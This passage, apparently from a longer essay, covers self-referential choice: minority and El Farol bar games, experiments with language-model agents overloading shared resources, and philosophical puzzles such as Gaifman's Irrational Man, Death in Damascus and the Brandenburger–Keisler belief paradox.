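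Boschetti remarks that randomising is not optimal in this game, but for the group that is true only when memories are about 5 or longer. With shorter memories, all 101 players would do better if they dropped their tables and tossed coins. For a single player, randomising is as good as any other strategy when everyone else tosses coins.

### Why learning makes the crowding worse

This example covers only the rounds that follow the sequence 01, in a game where players have a memory of 2. The first time 01 comes up, the tables have no record for it, so the players divide roughly evenly. If side 1 wins narrowly, every table that names side 1 after 01 gains a point. The next time 01 comes up, players whose tables name different sides will tend to follow the table that just gained a point. Only players whose tables both name side 0, about a quarter of the group, are sure to join that side. So about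 75 per cent join side 1, and side 0 wins. The tables that name side 0 then gain a point, which levels the scores, and the third time 01 comes up the players divide roughly evenly again.

Half the rounds therefore turn out about as well as if the players had tossed coins, while the other half may have only about 25 winners. Each player sensibly follows the advice that has worked best so far, but most of the others have seen the same result and drawn the same conclusion.

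Giving players more tables strengthens the swing. With six tables each, only one player in 64 would have no table that lists side 1 after 01. Manuca and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which every player holds every possible table. Every second time a given sequence comes up, all the players join the same side and lose, as in the proof about shared rules. An average of about 23 of the 101 players would win each round.

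The swing depends on the extra point still deciding players' choices when the sequence returns, about 2ᵐ rounds later. Meanwhile, other sequences change the scores of each player's two tables, and the gap between those scores drifts like a random walk. Manuca and colleagues estimate that the gap is back where it started with probability roughly 1/√(2ᵐ), so about N/√(2ᵐ) players still choose by the extra point. Chance alone produces an imbalance of about √N. The swing dominates as long as N/√(2ᵐ) is greater than √N, or equivalently, 2ᵐ is less than N. For 101 players, this rough estimate puts the change between m = 6 and m = 7, which is slightly too high.

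Near the best value of m, the swing has mostly died away, but the scores still lead some players to the side that others are neglecting. With very long memories, each sequence comes up so rarely that the scores are little guide to it, and players in effect choose at random between their two tables. The spread is the same as with coin-tossing, but this is not the coin-tossing equilibrium, because after some sequences more players hold two tables that both name side 1 than hold two that both name side 0. Side 0 is then the better choice whenever that sequence returns.

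The swing also removes any information that the players could use. Savit and colleagues found that when m was 4, side 1 won almost exactly half the time after every sequence of four winners. Sequences of five did contain clues to the next winner, but players with a memory of 4 couldn't see them. The short-memory game is therefore efficient in the economists' sense that traders have already used up all the available information, yet its players do worse than coin-tossers. No player won significantly more than half the time until m reached 6, when some began to do so.

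Part of the problem is that players ignore their own effect on the total. Suppose a player is one of 51 on the losing side, and the table they didn't use listed the winning side. That table gains a point, even though the player would still have lost by following it, because their switch would have made the other side the majority. *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* found that the agents' own effect on the total plays a key role in a related model, even though each agent contributes only a tiny share of that total.

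### Does the history matter?

The physicist Andrea Cavagna disputed that the players learn from the sequence of past winners. Yeung and Zhang report that he replaced the true history with a random one and found almost the same volatility, as long as all the players received the same random history at the same time.

Yeung and Zhang's review partly answers this. With random signals, coordination still changes from bad to good at the same ratio of rows to players, but volatility differs slightly in the long-memory range. Real histories contain some sequences more often than others, while random signals all occur equally often.

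Cavagna's result shows that players don't succeed or fail by finding patterns in the record, but the explanation of the swing still holds. The sequence 01 is only a cue that everyone receives, and a random number would work as well. The past still affects the players through their tables' scores, which count real wins and losses whatever the cue was.

If a common cue causes the crowding, separate cues should reduce it. In *Learning, competition and cooperation in simple games*, de Cara, Pla and Guinea let each player act on an individual history and left the other rules unchanged. The group's behaviour changed drastically, and the players organised themselves better.

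### People

People don't seem to settle into these equilibria either. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) cites experiments by Thorsten Chmura and Thomas Pitz in which the players' numbers oscillated, often reached extremes and rarely converged to a Nash equilibrium. It also cites Duncan Whitehead's theoretical result that if people repeat whatever has worked for them, some should eventually always go to the bar and the rest never go. That would be the efficient arrangement, with 59 regulars and 41 people who always miss out.

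More thinking may not help. Takata and colleagues cite simulations by William Rand and Forrest Stonedahl in which agents who used more computation made less efficient use of the bar.

### Language models

Copies of a language model nearly meet the conditions of the proof about shared rules because they have the same training and often the same instructions, although most systems add some randomness when the model picks its words. Even a slight tendency to act alike makes attendance vary more. Mori and Johnson show that if every pair of N players has a correlation of ρ between their choices, the variance of attendance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent players. With 101 players, a correlation of just 0.01 doubles the variance.

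Takata and colleagues placed 20 agents run by GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more were inside. The agents moved one square at a time, could exchange messages with others nearby, and kept their own written memories. Their instructions didn't tell them to want to go to the bar, but most went. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the threshold. Agents inside stayed 76.5 per cent of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42.4 per cent of the time when it was crowded. Agents that had been inside longer were less likely to leave.

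This group avoided the extremes of a full bar and an empty one, but everyone inside is still uncomfortable when attendance is just above the threshold. The set-up is also much easier than Arthur's, because agents could react to a crowd as it formed, whereas Arthur's people commit before they know who else is coming. The agents also had different information, because their positions, memories and conversations differed.

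Mori and Johnson stayed closer to the original problem. In each round, three or four agents who could not communicate decided whether to use a resource with room for one or two of them. An agent scored 1 for going when there was room or for staying away when there was an overload, and −1 otherwise. The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. The larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. Mori and Johnson did 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds each.

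With four agents and room for two, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had tried to use the resource with probability one half, so that average demand matched capacity, the rate would have been 31.25 per cent. With three agents and room for one, the matching probability is one third, which gives an overload rate of 25.9 per cent. In the three-agent setting, the models' overload rate depended heavily on the personality assigned in the prompt. Groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 25 per cent of rounds when told to be cautious, 70 per cent when told to be contrarian, and 89 per cent when told to be optimistic.

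The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence that more capable models coordinate worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the number of agents, the capacity, the personalities and the method of adding randomness, and they report no confidence intervals. The 72.5 per cent overload rate is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. An overload requires at least three of the four agents to go, so at that rate the average agent would have been part of an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. But the paper places 19 of its 20 larger-model agents from four-agent games in a cluster whose members were part of an overload in an average of only 21 per cent of rounds.

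The random baseline also needs care, because the agents' own rewards don't encourage it. Suppose all four agents go with the same probability p. Going wins if at most one of the other three goes, and staying away wins only if all three go. The two choices are equally good when (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³, which gives a mixed equilibrium at p ≈ 0.65. At that probability, the resource is overloaded in about 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than this, and only the larger ones did worse. Much of the overload may therefore come from the payoffs, which David Wolpert and colleagues redesigned in their version of the bar problem.

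In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (November 2026), Ilami and Heydari asked whether agents do better if they can see more of what the others have done. Ten copies of a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, played 20 rounds of a bar game. An agent that went to the bar scored 10 if at most six agents went and −2 if more did, while an agent that stayed home scored 1. By default, agents saw only their own history and the previous round's attendance. The researchers then added links that let one agent see another's past choices.

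Without any links between agents, the group's total payoff averaged 192, with later rounds counting slightly less than earlier ones. When every agent could see every other, it fell to 125. By the same measure, ten agents tossing fair coins would do much better, averaging about 510, and exactly six going every time would earn about 821. Ten agents who always stayed home would get 128. Ten agents in a mixed equilibrium would get the same total, since each would have to expect a payoff of 1 per round whether it went or stayed. The coin-tossers do better only because each goes less often than is individually worthwhile. Douglas Hofstadter's concept of superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that similar players will choose alike, addresses whether that restraint could be rational.

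Ilami and Heydari's explanation is that agents' choices become more correlated when they see more of one another. In the bar game, agents tended to avoid the choice that the agents they could see had just made. An agent who stays home after a crowded night makes room for the others, but the bar is left empty if ten do so at once. The arrangement of the links also mattered. With 40 links, the worst arrangement was two close-knit groups joined by a narrow bridge.

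These results come from one small model and one crowding game. The prompt told agents that going was usually the better choice, and the researchers chose that wording and the capacity after trial runs so that the agents would not all stay home. The drop from 192 to 125 is still informative because the two conditions used the same prompt and payoffs and differed only in how much agents could see of one another.

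## Choices that depend on whether they are rational

Voters' and bar-goers' choices affect the vote share or attendance, which then determines how good those choices were. The circularity is more direct when the value of a choice depends on whether that choice is rational, and it can then arise even for a person deciding alone. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), the philosopher Haim Gaifman compares such cases with sentences about their own truth and argues that rational choice needs a ban on circular reasoning much like the one logicians have proposed for truth.

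### Sentences about their own truth

The Liar is the sentence "This sentence is false." If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. One response is that it is neither, which philosophers call a truth-value gap. The usual example of a gap is "The king of France is bald", since France has no king.

The Strengthened Liar is designed to defeat that response. One version is the sentence "This sentence is not true." If the sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true. But that is what it asserts, so it seems to be true.

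The Truth Teller is the sentence "This sentence is true." We can call it either true or false without contradiction, but nothing determines which it is.

Gaifman finds the same fault in all three. To check a sentence about another sentence's truth, we have to check the other sentence. Here the other sentence is the one we started with, so the check never ends. The sentence has no truth conditions, so nothing in the world could make it true or false. This also resolves the Strengthened Liar, because the step from "it is not true" to "so it is true" assumes that the sentence makes a claim. The diagnosis derives from Bertrand Russell, who blocked such paradoxes by arranging statements in levels and letting each refer only to lower ones.

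### A bonus for irrationality

In Gaifman's puzzle of the Irrational Man, Mr Z shows Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam can take the left box or both boxes. Before Adam chooses, Mr Z promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Adam knows that Mr Z is honest and reasons perfectly.

Without the bonus, Adam should take both boxes, so taking one box looks irrational and would bring him $110 with the bonus. But taking one box in order to get $110 is rational, so Mr Z pays no bonus and Adam leaves with $10. If Adam foresees this and takes both boxes as the new "irrational" choice, that choice becomes rational for the same reason, and he again gets no bonus. Whichever he chooses, he will immediately wish he had chosen the other.

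Gaifman gives two definitions of rational choice. A choice is strongly rational if the agent believes of every alternative that it is no better. It is weakly rational if there is no alternative that the agent believes to be better. Picking one of two sealed envelopes with no view of how they compare is weakly rational but not strongly rational. This is a rationality gap, in which the agent believes neither that the choice is best nor that it isn't. Mr Z's offer leads to a paradox under either definition.

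Adam might decide that he is in such a gap, that nobody can satisfy the bonus condition, and that he should ignore it and take both boxes for $20. The puzzle then returns, as in the Strengthened Liar. If taking both boxes is now the only rational choice, taking one is irrational, so it would earn the bonus and bring him $110.

A companion puzzle, the Rational Man, is the same except that Mr Z pays the $100 for acting rationally. To compare the two, suppose that a choice is rational exactly when it pays at least as much as the alternative, with any bonus included. Adam's two choices can be labelled rational or irrational in four ways, and each labelling determines what the choices would pay.

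| Choices labelled rational | Payoffs if irrationality earns the bonus | Payoffs if rationality earns the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Only taking both boxes | One box $110, both $20 | One box $10, both $120 |
| Only taking one box | One box $10, both $120 | One box $110, both $20 |
| Both choices | One box $10, both $20 | One box $110, both $120 |
| Neither choice | One box $110, both $120 | One box $10, both $20 |

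When irrationality earns the bonus, every labelling conflicts with the payoffs it produces, just as every forecast was wrong in the election where voters back the apparent loser. When rationality earns the bonus, the labellings in the top two rows are both consistent, like the two correct forecasts in the bandwagon election. Taking one box would then be rational if it counted as rational, which is the same defect as the Truth Teller's.

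Gaifman's answer to the Rational Man is that Adam should take both boxes, expect $120 and get it. Oddly, the bonus gives him no extra reason to do so. Suppose the second box is locked and a locksmith charges $11 to open it. Adam shouldn't pay $11 to get $10. If he pays because he thinks opening the box will earn him the bonus for rationality, he acts irrationally and loses the bonus. He should choose as though he had never heard of the bonus. This rule also selects the top row of the table over the one below it, which the payoffs alone could not do.

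The same rule solves the Irrational Man. It excludes the bonus from Adam's deliberation, so he takes both boxes and leaves with $20. Gaifman thinks no weaker rule will work. Someone suggested to him that Adam could rationally toss a coin, since he can't tell which choice is better. But if tossing a coin is rational, it earns no bonus and yields $15 on average, so taking both boxes is better and the circular reasoning starts again.

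Unlike the Liar, Mr Z's condition has a truth value once Adam has acted. If Adam grabs one box on a whim, he has chosen irrationally and gets $110. Other people can discuss this possibility, but Adam can't use it as a reason while he deliberates. Gaifman compares it to the remark "There is a finch in the garden, but G. E. Moore doesn't believe it," which anyone except the philosopher Moore can sensibly make.

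Adam could still get drunk beforehand in the hope of acting on a whim. That would be a rational choice about a later choice, and Gaifman allows people to reason about their future choices. No one disputes that the puzzle rewards irrational people. Defenders of causal decision theory say the same about the case of the twins who swap objects, but people disagree about which of those twins are irrational.

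### Cassandra's second prediction

Expert advice can produce the same circle, and it is more common than offers of money for irrationality. In Gaifman's modern version of the Cassandra legend, Eve's friend Clive asks her to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting what people will do, tells Eve that Clive probably won't keep his promise and that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

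Not lending has a utility of 0. The table shows the possible results of lending.

| Result of lending | Utility | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Eve loses the money | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Lending is worth 9.1 + 1.4 − 1.6 = 8.9 by Eve's own probabilities and 2.6 + 2.1 − 8 = −3.3 by Cassandra's. Eve takes a weighted average of the two opinions, giving Cassandra a weight of 0.8 based on her record. Lending is then worth 0.2 × 8.9 + 0.8 × (−3.3) = −0.86, so Eve should refuse.

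If Eve refuses, however, Cassandra's second prediction is wrong and her record gets worse. Suppose Cassandra's weight falls to 0.7. Lending is then worth 0.3 × 8.9 + 0.7 × (−3.3) = 0.36, so Eve should lend. But if Eve lends, the prediction is right, Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, and lending is worth even less than −0.86. Whichever option Eve chooses, the resulting weight supports the other one. Lending is worth more than zero only when Cassandra's weight is below about 0.73, so this circle appears whenever a wrong prediction would put her weight below that threshold and a correct one would put it above.

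A much simpler way of using experts has the same problem. Suppose Eve takes the advice of anyone who has been right in at least 80 per cent of five or more predictions, and otherwise follows her own inclination, which is to lend. Cassandra, who has been right seven times out of eight, advises her to refuse. If Eve lends, Cassandra's record becomes eight out of nine, or 89 per cent, and Eve should have taken her advice. If Eve refuses, the record becomes seven out of nine, or 78 per cent, so Cassandra no longer counts as an expert and Eve should have lent.

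Gaifman pairs Cassandra with Jonah, who gives advice and adds that the listener will take it. Taking the advice improves Jonah's record, which strengthens the case for having taken it. Suppose Cassandra had started with a weight of 0.7 and predicted that Eve would refuse. If Eve refused, the correct prediction might raise Cassandra's weight to 0.8, and refusing would then turn out right. If Eve lent the money instead, Cassandra's weight would fall and lending would look right. Either choice would be self-confirming, as either labelling is in the Rational Man.

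Gaifman's solution is that Eve can't use Cassandra as a guide to a choice and also use that choice as evidence about Cassandra in the same deliberation. She should disregard the second prediction, leave the weight at 0.8 and refuse the loan. The failed prediction goes into Cassandra's record for later use.

This stops the circle, but the rational choice then depends heavily on where one choice ends and the next begins. Suppose Cassandra's prediction was only about that day and Clive asks again the next morning. Eve's refusal is now a past choice, which Gaifman lets her take into account. Cassandra's weight is 0.7 and lending is worth 0.36, so Eve should lend, even though she has learned nothing new about Clive overnight.

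### Keeping the choosing out of the reasons

Gaifman generalises these solutions into what he calls the acyclicity principle. An agent's reasons for choosing an action, A, can refer to A, its consequences and the other options, but not to the agent's choosing of A, whether directly or through a chain of other facts. In the Irrational Man, the agent can reason that $20 is more than $10, but not that taking both boxes for that reason would be rational and would lose the bonus that one box would have earned.

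Gaifman defends the principle as a matter of coherence, with the paradoxes as supporting evidence. If someone offers you $100 to open a window, you have a reason to open it. If the offer is instead for choosing to open it, all you can do is open the window and make it look deliberate, because you can't produce an intention in yourself merely in order to have it. Gaifman thinks people can bring about acts but not their own reasons for them.

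Signals are an exception. A man goes to the airport to meet a friend who doesn't need his help, because he wants her to know that he chose to come. His reason refers to his own choice, but only as something he wants her to believe. The exception would also help Adam if Mr Z were fallible and didn't know that Adam had heard about the bonus, because Adam could then take one box to look irrational.

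Under the acyclicity principle, you can't use an estimate of how likely you are to choose A in deciding whether to choose A, because the estimate refers to that choice. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn had already reached similar conclusions. Levi held that agents can't know what they will choose while they are still deliberating, because knowing it would end the deliberation. Spohn held that agents shouldn't assign any probabilities to their own options. Gaifman derives both views from acyclicity, which he also uses to argue against superrationality.

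Some ordinary cases look like exceptions. A man who is slow at arithmetic may sensibly believe a quicker friend who knows his preferences and tells him which option he will choose. Gaifman replies that the man has already chosen whichever option the calculation favours, and is using his friend as a calculator. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin has already chosen to randomise, and can assign odds to how the coin will land.

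Gaifman is less convincing about people who think they will probably accept a job but are still deciding. On his account, they have handed the decision to an inner partner who acts on feeling and whose habits they know. That fits some people, but others are still weighing reasons when they estimate how likely they are to accept. Gaifman concedes that the line between deliberation and intuition is often hopelessly blurred, and says that a theorist may draw it arbitrarily to get a coherent account.

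### The crocodile

In 2016 the philosopher Stamatios Gerogiorgakis offered an ancient puzzle as a counterexample to Gaifman's solution. A crocodile has seized a child. It promises the parents that it will return the child if they correctly predict what it will do, and eat the child if they don't. Spalding (2025) goes through the possibilities in *What Logic And Game Theory Says About The Crocodile Paradox*. If the parents predict that the crocodile will return the child, it can keep its promise by doing either. If they predict that it will eat the child, it can't keep its promise, because eating the child would make the prediction correct and returning the child would make it wrong.

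Gerogiorgakis treats this as a game in which each side has two choices. In the Nash equilibrium, the parents predict the worst and the crocodile eats the child. The parents wouldn't regret their prediction whatever the crocodile did. But since the prediction is correct, the crocodile owes them the child, and if it returns the child, the prediction is wrong. Gerogiorgakis concludes that the parents face a rationality gap. They predicted only the crocodile's choice, not their own, so they obeyed both Spohn's rule and Gaifman's and still ended up in a circle. Unlike in the Liar, the circle starts only if they choose to predict the worst.

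The example shows that a restriction on one player's reasons can't remove every circle from a game. It does less damage to the acyclicity principle itself, because the circle lies in the crocodile's promise and not in the parents' reasons. Once the parents predict that the crocodile won't return their child, it will break its promise whatever it does. They then face ordinary uncertainty about how it will break it.

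A small change to the promise also removes the circle. Suppose the crocodile promises to return the child if the parents predict correctly, and promises nothing if they are wrong. If they predict that it will eat the child, it can avoid breaking its promise only by returning the child. The parents should therefore make that prediction if the crocodile is honest.

### When the meaning of "rational" shifts

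The philosopher Robert Koons lets the meaning of "rational" vary with context, whereas Gaifman keeps it fixed and excludes some statements from deliberation. Koons's dissertation, *Analogues of the Liar Paradox in Systems of Epistemic Logic* (1987), constructs paradoxes like the Liar in which "provable", "self-evident" or "justifiable" replaces "true". He argues that game theorists rely on plausible principles of rationality that are inconsistent in their naive form. One of his paradoxes, about agents who reason about their own reasoning, doesn't need a self-referring sentence.

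Koons adapts a treatment of the Liar by Charles Parsons and Tyler Burge, in which the level of "true" depends on the context. When someone reflects on the Strengthened Liar and concludes that it isn't true, "true" has a higher level in that conclusion than in the sentence itself. The two uses therefore don't contradict each other, just as two people don't contradict each other when one says "I am hungry" and the other says "I am not."

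This approach could give Adam different advice. Suppose Mr Z uses "irrational" at a level where only the contents of the boxes matter. Taking one box is then irrational in his sense and pays $110. At the next level, where Adam takes the offer into account, taking one box is rational, and there is no contradiction. This works only if Mr Z does mean the word in the lower-level sense, so the theory needs to say how context determines which level a speaker means. Koons (1992) gives a detailed account of this.

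Koons applied his theory to puzzles about reputation, such as the chain-store paradox. Suppose a chain has shops in 20 towns, and a different rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. The chain earns 5 in a town without a rival and 2 if it shares the market. If it starts a price war, it earns nothing and the rival loses money. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain will share, and the rival will open. Since that outcome is certain, a price war in the nineteenth town can't deter anyone either. The same argument applies to each earlier town, so the chain never fights. Yet if an early price war kept even one later rival away, the chain would lose 2 and gain 3.

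An early price war is rational for a chain only while its rivals have good reason to think it isn't, because whether the war deters them depends on what they think is rational. If they are sure that a rational chain never fights, a price war will make them doubt what they believed about this one, and some may stay away. Fighting is then profitable, so a rational chain would fight. But if they expect a rational chain to fight early for show, they learn nothing from a price war about what the chain will do later, so the war deters nobody and isn't profitable.

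Koons traces such puzzles to the assumption of mutual belief, in which the players all believe that they are all rational, believe that the others believe it, and so on. If "justifiable" has levels, the rivals can correctly judge at one level that fighting is unjustifiable, while the chain correctly judges at a higher level that fighting is justifiable. Koons believes this kind of analysis helps explain how rules and institutions arise among rational agents.

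### Death in Damascus

Other philosophers let agents use predictions of their own choices, arguing that a rational choice should draw on everything the agent believes and that what the agent is about to do can be evidence about the world. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes their standard example from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

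Now suppose the man knows how Death works. Weeks in advance, Death predicts which city the man will be in and writes it in a book. His predictions are highly reliable, and the man dies if he is in the city Death wrote down. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, assigns a value of 10 to survival and subtracts 1 for the journey.

| | Death's book says Damascus | Death's book says Aleppo |
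|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let q be the man's probability that the book says Aleppo. In causal decision theory, staying is worth 10q, and going is worth 9(1 − q) − q, or 9 − 10q. They are equal when q is 0.45. Below that, he should go, but the more confident he is that he will go, the more confident he is that the book says Aleppo. Once q rises above 0.45, he should stay, which makes him think that the book says Damascus.

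The philosopher Brian Skyrms models this as a gradual process. The man has a degree of belief, x, that he will go. At each stage he works out which option looks better and increases his belief that he will take it. Skyrms says that rules like this "seek the good". The man's new belief changes his view of where Death will be, so he compares the options again. The process stops when he is certain what he will do, or when the options look equally good and so give him no reason to change his mind.

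If Death's predictions are almost perfect, q is almost equal to x. Suppose the man starts with x at 0.2, so that staying is worth 2 and going is worth 7. If he raises x by 0.02 for every unit of difference between the two values, x goes to 0.3, then 0.36, then 0.396, and approaches 0.45. If he raises it by 0.1 per unit, x jumps back and forth between 0.2 and 0.7 forever. The pollster had the same problem, and smaller corrections solve it here too. Armendt notes that continuous adjustment is certain to settle.

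After deliberating, the man therefore believes with a probability of about 0.45 that he will go, or 0.449 if Death is right 99 per cent of the time. Khan gives the figure as 0.474. That would be correct if the journey did not lower the man's payoff when he dies in Aleppo, but in the table it does.

The example also shows a drawback of banning such predictions. With Death right 99 per cent of the time, q = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), so any opinion about where Death will be commits the man to an opinion about what he will do. Under Gaifman's principle, if the man judges that his choice has no bearing on an appointment made weeks ago, he has to treat the two as independent, however good Death's record is. He then needs some other estimate of q, which the principle doesn't supply. If he settles on even odds, staying is worth 5 and going is worth 4, so he stays. Gaifman accepts that the choice does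 bear on the prediction in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is reliable. If the man accepts the same about his appointment, he should also stay.

### What to do at equilibrium

The philosophers who follow Skyrms disagree about how much reaching equilibrium matters. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) holds that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision. As Armendt explains, Arntzenius concludes that an ideally rational person is always at equilibrium, and he counts being 0.45 confident of going as itself a mixed decision. James Joyce argues that information from one's own deliberation is free, so the man must use all of it before he acts. This takes him to equilibrium, where he can choose either city.

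Armendt thinks both views add an unnecessary requirement to causal decision theory. The theory evaluates the options at every moment, and whenever deliberation ends, the man should do what looks best given his current beliefs. Thinking takes time, so stopping early can be rational. Someone who can see that deliberation will end in a tie may as well just pick an option.

On all three accounts the options are tied at equilibrium, which is why critics doubt that reaching equilibrium settles what to do. Staying and going are each worth 4.5, so the man has no reason to prefer his equilibrium odds to any others, just as Holmes has no reason to prefer odds of 0.4. Once the man sets out for Aleppo, he will think that Death is waiting there and wish he had stayed. Armendt accepts this regret as unavoidable.

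In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that the mixed-decision solution miscalculates expected utility in many of the cases it is meant for, and tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal. Schwarz points out that every decision problem provably has an equilibrium if we model indecision as Skyrms does, but that some problems may have none if we don't.

Tossing a real coin might help the man more than a state of belief, because if Death can predict him but not the coin, he has about an even chance of survival. But the original problem does not include this option, and Paul Weirich rules it out by supposing that Death hunts down anyone who randomises.

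The figure of 4.5 is suspicious because it treats the man's prospects as roughly even, although he believes that Death is 99 per cent reliable and so that he will almost certainly die. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes a related objection, that causal reasoning treats Death as able to predict everything the man does except his final decision. In its version the journey costs $1,000, and the right choice is to stay in Damascus and save the money. Evidential decision theory also recommends staying. With a 99 per cent reliable predictor, staying is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and going is worth 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9.

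Some philosophers hoped that deliberation would bring evidential and causal decision theory together. Ellery Eells argued that Death can predict the man only through his beliefs and desires, so once the man fully knows these himself, his act gives him no further evidence about where Death will be. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger models this as a process in which the link between act and state fades as the agent deliberates, and finds that it brings the two theories into agreement on Newcomb's problem.

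Khan shows that it doesn't generally work for Death in Damascus. The man begins with two probabilities that Death is in Aleppo, one if he goes and one if he stays. Suppose these move towards each other at the same rate until they meet at their average. If the starting probabilities add up to more than 0.9, he ends up certain that he will stay, and if they add up to less, certain that he will go. He keeps his initial inclination only if the sum is exactly 0.9. For a 99 per cent reliable predictor, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, which add up to 1, so the evidential deliberator stays, while the causal one remains undecided.

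Andy Egan used a similar problem, the Murder Lesion, as an objection to causal decision theory. Mary is considering shooting a rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a good shot, but most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that causes both the attempt and the miss. While she doubts she will shoot, she might put her chance of hitting at 80 per cent, which makes shooting worth 6. Once she expects to shoot, she will think she probably has the lesion. If her estimated chance of hitting falls to 20 per cent, shooting is worth −6.

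Egan finds it clearly irrational to shoot, and faults causal decision theory for recommending it. Armendt answers that the theory recommends shooting only while Mary thinks she would hit. After one step of deliberation it recommends not shooting, and after another it may recommend shooting again. He thinks Egan's intuition comes from stopping after the first step without giving a reason. Armendt's answer shows that the theory's advice is consistent with Mary's beliefs at each moment. But it won't satisfy anyone who thinks she shouldn't shoot at all, because at equilibrium the theory rates shooting and not shooting equally.

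### Choices that defeat or support themselves

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden use "Decision Dependence" for the view that what you ought to do, given your beliefs, sometimes depends on what you believe you will do. Their paper *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015) is named after two forms this dependence can take. Death in Damascus is self-frustrating because expecting to take an option makes that option look worse.

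The decision becomes self-reinforcing if Death is replaced by a benefactor who has left a prize worth 10 in the city where she predicted the man would be. Travelling still reduces his payoff by 1. Staying is worth 10(1 − q) and going is worth 10q − 1, where q is the probability that the prize is in Aleppo. The two are equal when q is 0.55. If the benefactor is almost always right, a man who thinks he is more than 55 per cent likely to go will see going as the better option, and will grow more confident that he will go until he is sure. A man who starts below 55 per cent becomes sure that he will stay.

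Both men are at equilibrium, and neither foresees any regret, but the one who stays can expect about 10 and the one who travels about 9. Each step of the traveller's reasoning was correct by causal decision theory, and he ends up in Aleppo only because he began by expecting to go there.

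## Why players cannot fully model one another

The traveller in Damascus has to predict someone who has already made up his mind. Two players who choose at the same time have a harder task because each has to predict the other's predictions. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies and Ann wins if the coins match. Showing heads is rational for Ann if she thinks Bob is more likely to show heads than tails. If she also thinks Bob is rational, she expects his choice to depend on what he thinks she will do, so she needs beliefs about his beliefs. His beliefs include beliefs about what she expects him to do, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes uncertainty about what other players will do from uncertainty about what they are thinking.

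Several theorems show that two players cannot both resolve these uncertainties completely and exactly. Some are about what players can believe, and others are about what they can compute or learn. Each depends on assumptions that we can relax.

### An impossible belief

In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006), Brandenburger and Keisler use a belief model that gives each of two players, Ann and Bob, a set of possible states. Each of Ann's states specifies which of Bob's states she considers possible, and each of Bob's specifies which of Ann's he considers possible. When the model describes a game, a state also includes the player's choice. In one of their examples, based on matching pennies, Ann is wrongly sure that Bob is in a particular state. Bob is also sure of Ann's state, and he is right about both her choice and her mistaken belief.

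The paradox depends on the difference between believing something and assuming it. Suppose Bob can be in one of four states, and he shows heads in the first two and tails in the others. Ann considers only the first two possible, so she believes every statement that is true in both, such as "Bob will show heads" and "Bob is not in the fourth state". She assumes a statement only if it is true in those two states and false in the others. She therefore assumes "Bob will show heads" but not "Bob is not in the fourth state", which is also true in the third state. An assumption is a player's strongest belief because it implies all of that player's other beliefs.

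Now consider this arrangement of beliefs:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

Suppose Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. She thinks Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. She does believe this, so in her view his assumption is right. She therefore doesn't believe that it is wrong, which contradicts what we supposed.

Suppose instead that she doesn't believe Bob's assumption is wrong. She believes he assumes that she does, so she must believe his assumption is wrong, which is again a contradiction. Nobody can have this combination of beliefs.

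This informal version relies on Ann knowing her own beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler's formal proof uses only her beliefs about Bob and his about her. Let D be the set of Ann's states in which she believes that Bob has ruled out the state she is in. Suppose that in some state x, she believes that Bob assumes D. Then in every state of Bob's that she considers possible, the states he considers possible are exactly those in D.

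If x is in D, Ann believes that Bob considers x possible, because he considers everything in D possible. But by the definition of D, she also believes that he has ruled x out. If x is not in D, Ann considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers x possible. In that state he considers only members of D possible, so x must be in D. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann has no such state.

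A hole in a belief model is a statement that is true in at least one state of one player but that the other player assumes in none of their states. A model is complete for a language if no statement in that language is a hole. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, which can describe the players' states and which states each considers possible, using words such as "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". At least one of six short statements is always a hole. These range from a trivial truth and "Bob rules out nothing" to "Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

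### Russell's paradox and the diagonal argument

Bertrand Russell's paradox concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem is a version with two players, Ann and Bob. It replaces set membership with one player considering a state of the other possible, so the self-reference runs from Ann to Bob and back to Ann.

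Both use a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor made famous. Suppose someone claims that a table contains every possible row of yeses and noes.

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
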